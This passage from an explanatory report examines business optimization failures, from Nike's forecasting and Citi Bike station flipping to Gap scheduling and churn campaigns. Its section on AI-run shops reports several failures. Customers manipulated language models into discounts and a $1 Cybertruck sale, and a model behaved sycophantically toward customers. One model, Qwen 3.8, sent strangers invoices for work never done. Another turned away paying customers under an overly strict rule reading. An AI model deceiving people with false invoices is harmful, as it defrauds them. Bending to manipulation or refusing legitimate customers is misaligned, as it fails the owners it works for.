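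Retraining takes time, so Instacart also added a quicker control. The app offers a product only if its estimated chance of being in stock meets a minimum, and Instacart can now change that minimum separately for each retailer, place or type of product. With a higher minimum, shoppers find more of what customers order, but the app hides some products that are in stock. Instacart found that customers who received everything they ordered were twice as likely to order again as those whose orders had many items missing.

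Instacart's forecasts became less useful in March 2020, but they probably did no harm by the standard of the first section. Without them, Instacart would have offered customers even more unavailable products.

### Bad training data at Unity

Unity makes software for building video games and sells advertising inside games. One of its tools, Audience Pinpointer, helps advertisers find the players most worth paying to reach. In early 2022 the tool became less accurate because of a fault in Unity's platform. Unity also lost the value of some of its training data, partly because it had taken in bad data from a large customer. Its chief executive, John Riccitiello, estimated that the problems would cost about $110 million that year, according to AllMind's *Q1 2022 Unity Software Inc Earnings Call* (2022).

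In this case the data were wrong, and Riccitiello described the advertising market as otherwise healthy. His account is somewhat credible because executives usually find it easier to blame the market than themselves. But investors would also find a temporary fault more reassuring than a lasting loss of business to competitors.

Bad training data can do damage for longer than a wrong address in a delivery system, because a model keeps the errors it has learned until someone retrains it on good data. Unity therefore expected to rebuild the data, then retrain and improve its models, and only then win back advertisers' spending. It expected about $66 million of the loss in the second quarter, $33 million in the third and $11 million in the fourth.

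Unity did not say how much each fault cost. Riccitiello said the faults also delayed new features, because engineers had to work on repairs. The $110 million is the difference between Unity's revenue and what it would have earned with a working tool, so it is not evidence that advertisers, or Unity, would have done better with no targeting tool at all. Unity said it was adding systems to monitor its data and raise alerts so that it could catch such faults sooner.

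### Lost and duplicate orders at Nike

In 2000, Nike began using software from i2 Technologies to forecast demand for its shoes and plan their production. The system ordered thousands too many Air Garnetts and thousands too few Air Jordans, according to CIO's *Nike Rebounds*, which puts the lost sales at more than $100 million. i2 blamed the way Nike had customized the software.

Much of the known trouble was in the data. Nike's spokespeople said staff had entered some orders in both the old and new systems, creating duplicates (Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Nike Accuses i2 of Being a Bad Fit*). Orders for Air Jordans went missing on their way to the factories.

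Such errors can be invisible in the totals. Suppose shops want 10,000 pairs of each of two models, and the system counts 3,000 pairs of one twice and loses 3,000 of the other. Nike then orders 13,000 pairs of the first and 7,000 of the second. The total of 20,000 is correct, but 3,000 pairs go unsold and 3,000 customers leave without the shoes they wanted. Nike's accounts fit this pattern. The value of its US inventory was 2% lower in February 2001 than in May 2000, even as the company struggled with excess shoes. That figure also includes clothing and equipment, however.

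In February 2001, Nike told investors in its *Form 8-K* (2001) that its new planning systems and processes had caused shortages, excesses and late deliveries. It cut its forecast of quarterly earnings from $0.50–0.55 a share to $0.34–0.38, a reduction of about $45 million in total.

The system caused only part of the shortfall. Nike's *Form 10-Q* (2001), its report for the quarter, also attributes it to weaker demand for mid-priced shoes in the US and the fall of the euro. Net income fell by a third, from $145.3 million to $97.4 million. Nike estimated that the overproduced shoes could reduce profit by up to $15 million that quarter, but it is unclear whether this included sales lost to shortages. Unlike the losses at Instacart and Unity, some of this harm came directly from the new system, because Nike would not have entered orders twice if it had kept only the old one.

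At first, Nike's staff manually downloaded the demand forecasts and reloaded them into the production planner, sometimes every week, and consultants built databases to bypass parts of the software. Nike said it had fixed the problems by November 2000, but by then the factories had the wrong orders. It expected to be selling off the excess shoes until late 2001.

That spring, Nike moved its short- and medium-range shoe planning to an SAP system that relied more on orders and invoices than on predictions. It kept the i2 forecasts for clothing, and its staff began checking whether its planning models' results were plausible. Nike's profits and share price took nearly three years to recover, according to Baseline, but by then the company was holding less stock and its gross margin had risen from 41.4% to 43.0% in a year.

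## What happens when people learn to exploit the system?

Unity's and Nike's systems received wrong data by accident, but an optimizer can also fail on correct data if people learn what triggers a payment or a price rise and then trigger it deliberately. This is the adversarial case of Goodhart's law. Unlike the airline passengers who bought the cheapest open seat, people who exploit a rule need to understand how the system works. Their actions also make the signal behind the rule less reliable. For example, an empty bicycle station is normally a good sign that people want bicycles there, but it becomes a worse one when people can earn money by emptying the station.

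### Points for moving bicycles

Citi Bike, which the ride-hailing company Lyft operates, has about 27,000 shared bicycles in and around New York. Commuters empty some docking stations and fill others, so a rider may find no bicycle or no free dock. Lyft uses trucks to even out the stations, and since 2016 Citi Bike has also rewarded riders, called Bike Angels, for taking bicycles from crowded stations to ones that are running low. Citi Bike's target metric is the availability of bicycles and docks, and it uses how full each station is as a proxy for need.

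Maag followed a group of these riders in Midtown Manhattan for The New York Times. Maag (2024), in *The Hustlers Who Make $6,000 a Month by Gaming Citi Bikes*, explains the points rule. Taking a bicycle from a full station earned up to four points, and docking it at an empty one earned up to four more. Anyone who moved at least four bicycles within 24 hours got triple points. At 20 cents a point, the best possible ride paid

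$(4 + 4) \times 3 \times \$0.20 = \$4.80$

The software updated the points every 15 minutes. At 10 a.m. one Tuesday in August 2024, seven riders began taking bicycles from a station on Broadway to one a block east, running back for more. By 10:14 the first station was empty and the second was full. A minute later the software offered $4.80 for each bicycle returned to Broadway, and the riders reversed direction. They called this "station flipping".

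Suppose two stations a block apart have 20 docks and 10 bicycles each. Neither needs help, so moving a bicycle between them earns nothing at first. A team with triple points could then do the following:

| Time | Bicycles at A | Bicycles at B | Rides since the last update | Lyft pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 10 | 10 | – | – |
| 10:15 | 0 | 20 | 10 from A to B | $0 |
| 10:30 | 20 | 0 | 20 from B to A | $96 |
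| 10:45 | 0 | 20 | 20 from A to B | $96 |

After 45 minutes, Lyft has paid $192, and the stations are less balanced than when the team started. Seven riders who kept this up would each earn about $55 an hour. If commuters had emptied station A instead, the count at 10:15 would have been the same, and paying people to bring bicycles back would have made sense. The count is accurate in both cases, so the fault is in the rule rather than the input. The rule pays people for correcting an imbalance without charging those who created it.

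Lyft could deduct as many points for causing an imbalance as it awards for correcting one, so that riders would gain nothing from a round trip. Riders could get around that by having friends outside the programme empty the stations. Lyft could also set the points in advance from each station's usual demand, so that a sudden shortage would not raise them, but riders would then earn fewer points for helping in real emergencies. *Smart Recommendations for Renting Bikes in Bike Sharing Systems* (2024) notes that researchers who studied Bike Angels proposed both offline and online incentive policies, and that Citi Bike adopted one of them.

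### Did the flipping make bicycles harder to find?

Several riders told Maag that Lyft had tolerated flipping since before the pandemic. In late August 2024, Lyft emailed the flippers, threatening to remove them from the programme if they continued. Fox 5 NY's *Lyft cracking down on Citi Bike riders cashing in big* also covered the campaign. A few days later, six of the riders were back at the Broadway station but making longer trips. The warning had not changed the payment for flipping, however, and in September an online map of the stations showed the old pattern again. Within four minutes, 22 of the 77 bicycles had left the station and 31 had appeared a block away, and docks at the two stations kept emptying and filling for three hours.

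The practice must have inconvenienced some people, and regular riders complained about it online. But someone who found one station empty could usually walk a block to the other. Lyft said that fewer than ten of its top 20 Angels had flipped stations, so the citywide effect was probably very small.

The New York City Comptroller's *Riding Forward* describes a much larger shortage of bicycles and docks, especially in the Bronx and upper Manhattan. The Comptroller found that riders in some outer neighbourhoods encountered empty stations or out-of-service docks more than 20% of the time at peak hours in June and July 2023. Flipping in Midtown can hardly explain that shortage. A better test of flipping's effect would compare how long the flipped stations stood empty before and after Lyft's warning, with similar stations nearby as a control.

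Lyft therefore wasted money, but there is no measured fall in bicycle availability across the city. The waste was also limited. Ten flippers each earning the $6,000 a month that Maag gives for ideal conditions would have cost Lyft $60,000 a month, and some of their rides were useful. The programme as a whole may well have made bicycles easier to find.

### Drivers who log off together

Ride-hailing companies raise fares when passengers outnumber available drivers. This "surge pricing" is meant to attract drivers and discourage passengers who can wait. The software counts only drivers who are logged in, so a group that logs off together can create an apparent shortage.

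Suppose 20 drivers are waiting at an airport when 20 passengers ask for a ride. At the normal pay of $20 per ride, the drivers would earn $400 in total. If they all log off until the surge adds $10 to the pay for each ride, and five passengers give up, the drivers earn $450 from the other 15, even though there were enough drivers for all 20. A driver who stays logged on can take a $20 fare immediately, and if enough drivers do this, the price won't rise. Drivers therefore have to coordinate, which is easier at airports, where they wait together and can talk.

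In the best-known press report, from 2019, the Washington television station WJLA described drivers at Reagan National Airport switching off their apps together and logging back on when the fare had risen. Two years earlier, Möhlmann and Zalmanson had reported in *Hands on the Wheel* that Uber drivers discussed the tactic in an online forum. Both sources are good evidence that some drivers tried it, but neither measures how often it worked.

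In *Anomalous Supply Shortages from Dynamic Pricing in On-Demand Mobility* (2020), Schröder and colleagues used game theory to work out when drivers gain from withholding their services, then searched records of ride prices for the short, repeated peaks that this would cause. Prices at Reagan National Airport fitted the pattern. The evidence is indirect because prices do not show which drivers were logged on, and a burst of arriving passengers can also cause a peak.

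When the tactic works, it worsens the service the system was built to improve, because passengers wait longer or give up while drivers sit idle. It is not known how much it has worsened service overall. Passengers pay the extra money drivers earn, and a company that takes a share of each fare may not lose money.

### The shop that could be talked into discounts

Flippers and drivers had to work out a rule before they could exploit it, but customers of a shop run by a language model can just ask for a lower price. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, ran a small experiment called Project Vend, in which they put Anthropic's model Claude in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a little fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Its customers were Anthropic employees, many of whom tried to trick Claude.

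The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers in the office chat. It had instructions to run a profitable shop and tools for doing so, but it was not an optimizer in the strict sense because it did not calculate which action would earn the most.

In the first phase, the shop lost money. Anthropic reports that customers talked the model into giving them many discount codes and some free goods, including a tungsten cube. The shop also offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. That discount cancels the profit on anything priced a third above cost. After one customer objected, the model announced it would end discount codes, but brought them back within days. The steepest loss came from a batch of metal cubes that the model priced below cost without checking what they were worth.

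Claude also made mistakes that nobody exploited. When one customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude only noted the request. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree with customers. If so, the cause was objective misspecification, because Claude had learned to please the person it was talking to rather than to make the profit the shop needed.

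Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes the same weakness across seven vending machines, none of which had made a meaningful profit. A customer got one model to include a "trust" score and a "business" score in every message, and it seemed to give those scores more weight than profit. It then offered $50 of store credit for $1, and another customer bought $50,000 of credit for $1,000. During the same promotion, it agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The model eventually cancelled the promotion's orders, so most of these losses never took effect.

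### What the second phase fixed

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared by late in the second phase. The business had expanded to New York and London, but it still could not reliably profit from even its most popular items.

Anthropic had switched to newer versions of Claude and given the model better tools, which let it see what each item had cost and collect payment before placing an order. One of the most effective changes was a simple procedure requiring the model to research the price and delivery time before answering a request. Prices and waiting times went up but became more realistic.

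A second AI agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. After it was introduced, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same weaknesses.

The improvement cannot be credited to the software alone, because the customers, Anthropic's staff, had also grown tired of pressing for discounts. Some still tried other tricks, such as buying gold bars below the market price. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee pointed out that US law bans such deals.

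Anthropic then let The Wall Street Journal's newsroom test the setups from both phases. The journalists talked the shop into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The shop's weekly profits in Anthropic's offices were a poor predictor of how it would do with customers who were still determined to exploit it.

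### AI-run businesses in 2026

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses, where bad purchasing did at least as much damage as clever customers. In April it opened a café in Stockholm run by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to a talk at the conference AI Engineer (2026), the model spent about $15,000 with suppliers and took in about $9,000, a loss of about $6,000 before fixed costs. Andon Labs said that the model over-ordered and was easy to fool. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) lists 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee suggested that older orders had dropped out of the text the model could process, so it could no longer take account of what it had bought. Results improved modestly after an OpenAI GPT model took over.

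A San Francisco shop run by Luna, a Claude-based agent, started with $100,000 and had $60,000 left by September, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* puts the loss at $62,000 after four months, so one outlet may have confused the money lost with the money left. The rent was $7,500 a month, which could account for much of the loss in either case. Luna also bought 1,000 toilet seat covers as merchandise and often reordered products that did not sell. The human in charge of the shop floor told Axios that the staff were "not pushing sales" (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026).

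The newest trial tested stronger models. On 30 November 2026 Andon Labs gave each of three models $1,000 for each of five businesses, which they had to invent and run for 77 hours. All 15 lost money, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the results by model:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
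|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending the least. It also turned away paying customers because it read a rule about 24-hour delivery too strictly. Claude Fable 5.2 made nearly all the sales but spent heavily on advertising. It turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, against about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, its revenue would have been about $1,640 and its five businesses would have nearly broken even, assuming the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil. Many new businesses run by people would also lose money in their first three days.

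In another trial, an AI model rather than a person exploited the system. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven models that each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. One, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices totalling more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The researchers cancelled the invoices. After 72 hours, the seven models had earned nothing and spent nearly $3,200, mostly on running costs.

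Simulated shops do much better. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra ran an imaginary vending business for a year and finished with an average of about $15,500. That trial lasts far longer and gives the model a business to run, so the difficulty of dealing with real customers is not the only reason for the gap.

All these shops were meant to make a profit, so any that lost money did worse than if they had never opened. None of the trials ran a matching shop under a human manager, which would be the fairer comparison for a company deciding whom to put in charge.

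## Does fitting staff hours closely to predicted demand reduce sales?

Andon Labs let a language model make nearly every decision in its shops. Retail chains commonly use software for a narrower task, deciding how many people should work in each shop and when. Wages are one of the largest costs a shop can control, so chains try to schedule no more hours than the expected customers require. In an experiment at the clothing chain Gap in 2015 and 2016, shops sold more and used slightly fewer hours of labour when managers gave staff steadier shifts.

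### From last year's sales to next week's shifts

Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, describe how retailers build a schedule. To plan week 20, the finance department takes the shop's sales or customer traffic from week 20 of the previous year and adjusts for business trends and the weather. A formula converts this forecast into hours of labour. The software gives full-time staff their hours first and divides the rest among part-timers according to their availability. Part-timers usually offer more hours than the shop needs, so many get a few hours each, at times that change from week to week.

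In its simplest form, this approach minimizes wages for a fixed forecast:

$\min_h \; w h \quad \text{subject to} \quad h \ge F/r$

Here $h$ is hours of labour, $w$ the hourly wage, $F$ forecast sales and $r$ the sales that each hour should support. An owner who wants profit has a different problem:

$\max_h \; m\,S(h) - w h$

where $m$ is the share of each sale left after paying for the goods, and $S(h)$ is what the shop sells with $h$ hours of labour. The first formula treats sales as given, while the second lets them depend on staffing. Profit is highest when one more hour earns exactly what it costs, or $m\,S'(h) = w$.

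Suppose the wage is $15, the margin is 40% and daily sales in dollars are $11{,}250 - 135{,}000/h$. The best choice is 60 hours, which brings in $9,000. Wages are then 10% of sales, about the average that Kesavan and Mani give for retail. Now suppose head office demands $180 of sales per hour of labour instead of $150, and forecasts each year's sales from the year before:

| Year | Forecast sales | Hours | Actual sales | Profit after wages |
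|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | $9,000 | 60 | $9,000 | $2,700 |
| 1 | $9,000 | 50 | $8,550 | $2,670 |
| 2 | $8,550 | 47.5 | $8,408 | $2,651 |
| 3 | $8,408 | 46.7 | $8,360 | $2,643 |
| Eventually | $8,334 | 46.3 | $8,334 | $2,639 |

Sales per hour of labour have risen 20% and wages have dropped to 8.3% of sales, so the shop looks more efficient while it makes less profit. The forecast also becomes accurate, as in the airline spiral. Williams and colleagues describe the same feedback loop in retail, where low staffing reduces one year's sales, which are then used to set the next year's hours. The example shop loses only about 2% of its profit because profit changes little near its maximum, but a cut to 30 hours would reduce profit by 17%.

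### Too few people at busy times

Several studies suggest that shops have too few staff at peak times. Mani, Kesavan and Swaminathan, in *Estimating the impact of understaffing on sales and profitability in retail stores*, analysed hourly records of customers, sales and labour from 41 stores of one large chain. They used a model based on queueing theory to calculate how many staff each store needed, and found that all 41 were systematically understaffed during a three-hour peak.

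Rogelio Oliva, who co-wrote a study of an apparel retailer, told MIT Sloan that staffing by customer traffic could bring the stores to 99% of their potential sales, a gain of perhaps 10%. That figure is an estimate, not a measured result. Retail Dive reported that the extra sales covered the extra wages only up to a point.

The effect of staffing on sales is hard to estimate because managers schedule more people when they expect more customers. Simply comparing busy and quiet days would therefore overstate how much the extra staff increased sales. In *Setting Retail Staffing Levels*, Fisher, Gallino and Netessine used records of planned and actual staffing to separate the effect of staffing from that of customer demand. When an employee unexpectedly misses a shift, for example, the shop has fewer staff but the same number of customers. They then tested their method in the field.

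This research supports matching staff to customer demand more closely, because a shop that is understaffed in its three busiest hours has matched them badly. If close matching itself reduces sales, it probably does so by making individual workers' hours unstable.

### The cost of changing people's hours

A wage-minimizing program treats an hour from a new recruit on an unfamiliar shift the same as an hour from an experienced colleague on a regular shift. *Call-Center Staff Scheduling Considering Performance Evolution under Emotional Stress* (2025) notes that scheduling methods rarely account for how the schedule itself affects people's performance. It includes one such effect, caused by stress, in the objective and reports better results on data from a Chinese bank's call centre, though only in computational tests.

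Unstable hours can also raise costs that don't appear in the weekly wage bill. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that staff turnover at one department store chain cost as much as 20% of payroll. At Gap, managers usually received only 8 to 12 paid hours to bring in a new recruit. About half of the part-timers who answered a survey had a second job, so they often couldn't stay late when the shop needed them.

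Turnover also makes schedules less stable. In Equitable Growth's *How corporate headquarters could support store managers in providing predictable work schedules*, a manager recalls entering "new hire" on the schedule in place of a name, hoping to recruit someone by that week. Once the new employee arrived, the manager had to rework the schedule around that person's availability.

Short gaps between shifts may also lead to sick leave. Shiri, Hakola and colleagues (2021), in *The associations of working hour characteristics with short sickness absence*, studied 4,046 employees of 338 Finnish shops. When more than a quarter of the gaps between shifts were under 11 hours, the odds of a one- to three-day sickness absence were about four times as high as when none were. The study was observational, so other pressures at busy times may explain some of the difference.

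### The Gap experiment

The best evidence on sales comes from a trial at 28 Gap stores in the San Francisco and Chicago areas, which ran from November 2015 to August 2016. Managers agreed to participate before they knew which group their store would join. The researchers ranked the stores by size and sales to make the groups similar, then assigned 25 of them at random. The other three had helped develop the changes and stayed in the treatment group, which made 19 treatment stores and 9 controls.

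Managers in the treatment stores agreed to try five changes:

- standard start and end times for shifts
- the same days and times for each worker from week to week
- a "soft guarantee" of at least 20 hours a week for a core group of part-timers
- an app for swapping shifts, which managers could also use to offer extra ones
- extra staff at set times in stores that seemed likely to sell more with them, at no cost to the store's budget

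All Gap stores had just begun to publish schedules two weeks ahead and had stopped using on-call shifts, which managers could cancel a few hours before they started. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of further scheduling changes, and the gain over Gap's older practices could have been larger.

Kesavan, Lambert, Williams and Pendem (2022) reported in *Doing Well by Doing Good* that sales rose by 3.3% and labour hours fell by 1.8%, so sales per labour hour rose by 5.1%. When a shop sells more with less labour, its profit cannot easily fall as it did in the earlier example, where sales per hour also rose. Unless the extra sales came from unprofitable discounts, the treatment stores also made more money.

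These figures count every store in its assigned group, no matter how few of the changes its manager made. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* also reports an estimate adjusted for how fully stores adopted the changes, which puts the productivity gain at 16.4%. That estimate depends on further assumptions about how the changes worked, so 5.1% is the safer figure.

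The 2018 report by Williams and colleagues gives a much larger sales increase of 7%. Soon's *What Happened When a Retailer Randomized Stable Scheduling?* (2026), from a company that sells scheduling software, explains that the 7% is the increase in median sales and the 3.3% is the average effect. The two can differ widely. If three shops sell $40,000, $60,000 and $200,000 a week and only the middle one improves, by 7%, the median rises 7% but the average rises only 1.4%. The 3.3% is the better guide to what a whole chain would gain.

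### Why did the stores sell more?

In the treatment stores, a larger share of visitors bought something and those who did spent more, but the number of visitors did not rise. Kesavan and his co-authors looked for reasons in interviews with managers and records of individual shifts, and concluded that staff made more effort and the stores ran more smoothly. One manager said that a worker who came in every Tuesday knew which signs to put up for that day's promotion.

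Steadier hours also seem to have made people more punctual. Managers said staff could remember when to leave home and which bus to take. When someone arrives late, a colleague may have to stay longer or miss a break, and the company pays for the extra time. Equitable Growth, which helped fund the study, attributes much of the labour savings to fewer late arrivals.

The shift-swapping app may also have contributed. In weeks when staff used it, they worked an average of one hour less than planned. Managers could cancel shifts that workers had offered to give up, so some of this reduction may have come from dropping shifts the store did not need.

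Another likely cause is that the treatment stores kept more of their experienced staff, who presumably sell more. Overall turnover did not change, but the people who left these stores had worked there for 10.8 fewer months on average.

The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the gain. The managers knew which group they were in and may have repeated what they had heard about the study's purpose. The schedules also changed little. In weeks with the new practices, 41% of shifts started or ended at least 15 minutes off the published time, compared with 46% in other weeks. The chance that two of a worker's shifts began in the same hour rose from 29% to 34%. Either modest improvements in stability have large effects, or something else in the bundle helped.

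Extra staff, which 13 of the 19 treatment stores received, probably explain some of the sales increase but not most of it. Gap spent about $31,200 on them in total, which pays for 2,600 hours at an assumed wage of $12 an hour. Gap's stores sold an average of $125 of goods per hour of labour, so those hours would account for about $325,000 of sales, or 11% of the $2.9 million increase estimated in the 2018 report. The share would be higher if the extra staff worked at especially busy times, or if the true increase was smaller, as the 2022 results suggest.

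### How much was the software's fault?

Gap's software, known in the company as PM, kept producing schedules for all 28 stores throughout the experiment. Managers in the treatment stores usually overrode some or all of its schedules. They had reason to, because PM didn't account for employees' skills and made it hard to copy a good schedule from week to week. At the start of the study, head office discouraged overrides. Some people there dismissed managers' complaints as "emotional scheduling", a term that software vendors had promoted.

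The managers' own schedules also took less time to prepare. One manager of a medium-sized store cut the weekly task from three or four hours to an hour and a half. PM was therefore failing to save managers time, which is one of the things such software is sold to do.

But much of the disruption came from head office, and better scheduling software could not have prevented it. Managers complained most about late changes to deliveries and promotions, and about visits by senior executives. One store expected 250 boxes and received 11. Another spent 70 hours of labour preparing for a visit that never took place. Head office also set each store's hours budget and sent district-wide emails highlighting overspending stores in red.

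Unpredictable hours extend beyond large chains. Farkas (2025), in *The Economic Incidence of Schedule Unpredictability in Hourly Work*, found them widespread at thousands of small American shops, cafés and bars.

Changes in the number of visitors explained only 30% of the week-to-week variation in Gap's payroll hours. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against fitting staff to demand, though it is good evidence against unstable schedules. A chain could match total hours to customer numbers while giving regular shifts to all but a few flexible workers, who would cover the peaks.

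The experiment compared PM's schedules, as managers already adjusted them, with schedules that managers had changed further. It did not test scheduling without PM, so it does not establish that Gap would have sold more without the software. Without PM, the stores might have had steadier hours, or a harried manager might have improvised every week. The results do suggest objective misspecification, because Gap could have had schedules that produced more sales with less labour, and PM's objective did not favour them.

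### Do steadier schedules help everywhere?

The Gap trial covered one clothing chain in two metropolitan areas for nine months. A 2025 working paper by Apaolaza, Gallino and Kwon covers 280 million shifts worked by 1.3 million people at 20 American retail chains, but it examines which staff leave, not how much the shops sell. Gallino and Apaolaza describe the findings in *The Solution to Service-Worker Churn* (2026).

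Chains that gave more notice generally kept more of their staff. Those that published schedules two to three weeks ahead lost about 5% of their workers a month, compared with 7% to 8% at chains that gave less than a week's notice. If every worker were equally likely to leave, about 54% of the staff would remain after a year at 5% a month, and about 39% at 7.5%.

Other results conflict with this. One chain gave 12 days' notice and lost fewer than 4% of its workers a month, while another with similar notice lost nearly twice that share. Chains that approved more requests for schedule changes tended to keep staff longer, but the chain with the lowest turnover approved only two-thirds of its requests. At two of the 20 chains, scheduling had almost no connection with turnover.

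The researchers also used LASSO, a form of regression that discards most of the candidate variables, to find which of 166 schedule measures best predicted who would leave. Short rests and tiring sequences of shifts were the strongest predictors in busy grocery and convenience shops. Fairness and consistency were stronger predictors in fashion and cosmetics, where staff depend on commissions and regular clients. This fits the result at Gap, but also suggests that a grocery chain might gain little from copying Gap's changes.

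These patterns predict turnover but have not been shown to cause it. A well-run chain may offer both long notice and better pay, and keep its staff because of the pay. When two measures usually occur together, such as short notice and irregular days, LASSO may keep one and drop the other almost by chance, so some of the differences between chains may not be real. Lower turnover would not guarantee higher sales, since a shop can keep all its staff and still schedule too few for a Saturday afternoon.

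## Why can targeting the likeliest buyers or leavers backfire?

Predicting which employees or customers will leave does not show what would make them stay. Companies often use software to predict which customers are most likely to buy, or to cancel a subscription, and spend their money on advertisements and special offers for those customers. But likely buyers may buy anyway, and an offer can prompt a wavering customer to leave. When a South American phone company called customers to recommend plans that suited them better, 10.0% left within three months, compared with 6.4% of similar customers it did not call.

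### Prediction and effect

A prediction model estimates $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability that a customer with characteristics $X$ will do $Y$, such as buy a product. To decide who should see an advertisement, a company needs a different quantity:

$E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X]$

Here $Y(1)$ is what a customer does after seeing the advertisement, and $Y(0)$ is what the same customer does without it. The incremental effect is the average difference between the two. As Braun and Schwartz explain in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (2024), one of the two outcomes is always hypothetical, because each person either sees the advertisement or doesn't. A company therefore has to estimate the effect by comparing groups of people, preferably groups chosen at random.

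Suppose an online shop has 1,000 regular customers and 1,000 newcomers. It earns $30 on each sale and can afford 1,000 advertisements at 50 cents each. Thirty percent of the regulars will buy whether or not they see an advertisement. Two percent of the newcomers will buy without an advertisement and 5% will buy with one.

| Who sees the advertisement | Buyers who saw it | Total sales | Profit after advertising |
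|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 320 | $9,600 |
| Regulars | 300 | 320 | $9,100 |
| Newcomers | 50 | 350 | $10,000 |

A model that predicts purchases well will choose the regulars. Advertising to them seems to cost only $1.67 per sale, compared with $10 for the newcomers, but it produces no extra sales, and better predictions of who will buy would not change that. Attribution, which means crediting a sale to an advertisement that came before it, makes this useless campaign look six times as efficient as the profitable one aimed at newcomers.

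Advertising to the regulars wastes $500, which lowers profit but not sales, so it worsens the shop's target metric only if that metric is profit. If the advertisement had put some regulars off, sales and profit would both have fallen. The cause in either case is objective misspecification, because the software maximizes the chance of a sale instead of how much the advertisement raises that chance.

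### The phone company's recommendations

*The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) describes the phone company's experiment. Customers bought a fixed amount of credit each month, which came with a bonus. If they ran out, they could buy more credit, but without the bonus. Those in the experiment paid about $37 a month for their plans on average and spent about $113 in total, so a larger plan would have saved them money. Managers hoped that customers on a more suitable plan would be less likely to leave.

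The company selected 64,147 customers for whom a larger plan would have been cheaper in each of the previous three months. It randomly assigned 10,058 of them to a control group and phoned the other 54,089 to recommend its two largest plans. Anyone who accepted within a month got $15 of extra credit in each of the next three months.

The calls raised the share of customers who left by 3.6 percentage points, or about 1,900 people. Those who stayed spent no more than the control group, so the company also lost revenue. The company wanted fewer departures, and comparison with a random control group shows that the calls caused more. But the company had chosen customers by their past usage, not by a predicted risk of leaving, so the experiment is stronger evidence against the offer than against targeting by risk.

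The campaign's harm appears only when the comparison with the control group includes everyone the company called. Only 828 customers accepted the offer, and 5.9% of them left, slightly less than in the control group, which could make the campaign look like a success. But those customers were probably more loyal to begin with, because customers who were already thinking of leaving had little reason to accept a new plan.

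Ascarza and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that many customers kept their phone plan out of habit, and the call may have led them to look at competitors too by showing them how easy it was to switch. In support of this, 8.2% of the customers who rejected the offer later changed to another of the company's plans, compared with 6.5% of the control group. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the kinds of customers who tended to accept.

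The other explanation is that the call drew customers' attention to how much they had been spending. The call did more damage among customers whose spending varied a lot from month to month (4.8 points, against 2.7 for the rest) and among those whose spending was falling (4.6 points, against 2.4). Both explanations are plausible, but the company had no record of whether the customers who left had joined a competitor, and nobody asked them why they left.

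To check whether any contact from the company would have driven people away, the researchers looked at another campaign, which texted customers an offer of a cheaper handset in return for an 18-month contract. Among customers who declined, 0.54% left, compared with 0.41% of those who received no message, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence about the phone campaign, because a text message is less intrusive than a call and these customers rarely left anyway.

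### Targeting by risk or by effect

The phone experiment also shows how little the risk of leaving can reveal about the effect of a call. The researchers picked out four groups of about 2,565 customers each, based on how much their spending varied and how far it exceeded their plan:

| Spending before the campaign | Left without a call | Left after a call | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
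| Variable, slightly above plan | 7.3% | 15.0% | +7.8 |
| Variable, far above plan | 6.8% | 14.3% | +7.5 |
| Steady, far above plan | 7.5% | 9.3% | +1.8 |
| Steady, slightly above plan | 8.8% | 8.1% | −0.7 |

Customers in the four groups left at similar rates without a call, but when they were called, departures roughly doubled in two groups and changed little in the others. The company had good reason not to call customers with variable spending. The case for calling the last group is much weaker, because the apparent benefit of 0.7 points is less than half its standard error of 1.55. Picking the best-looking of four groups also tends to overstate the benefit, a bias known as the optimizer's curse.

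Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, used two field experiments and machine learning to test the usual practice of targeting the customers most likely to leave. Targeting the customers whom the offer was most likely to influence, whatever their risk of leaving, prevented more departures than targeting those with the highest predicted risk. Because the study compared two ways of spending a retention budget, it shows that targeting by risk can waste money, but not that such campaigns generally leave a company with fewer customers than no campaign would.

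According to Stochastic Solutions, a consultancy, the customers most likely to leave can be poor targets because they are often dissatisfied and sometimes stay only out of lethargy. A call meant to keep them then prompts them to leave. The consultancy says this has happened repeatedly, especially with intrusive contact such as phone calls.

The value of each customer matters too. Rotterdam School of Management reports that Aurélie Lemmens recommends choosing customers by the extra profit an offer would bring. Lowering a $1,000 customer's risk of leaving by two percentage points is worth $20 before the cost of the offer, while lowering a $100 customer's risk by ten points is worth only $10.

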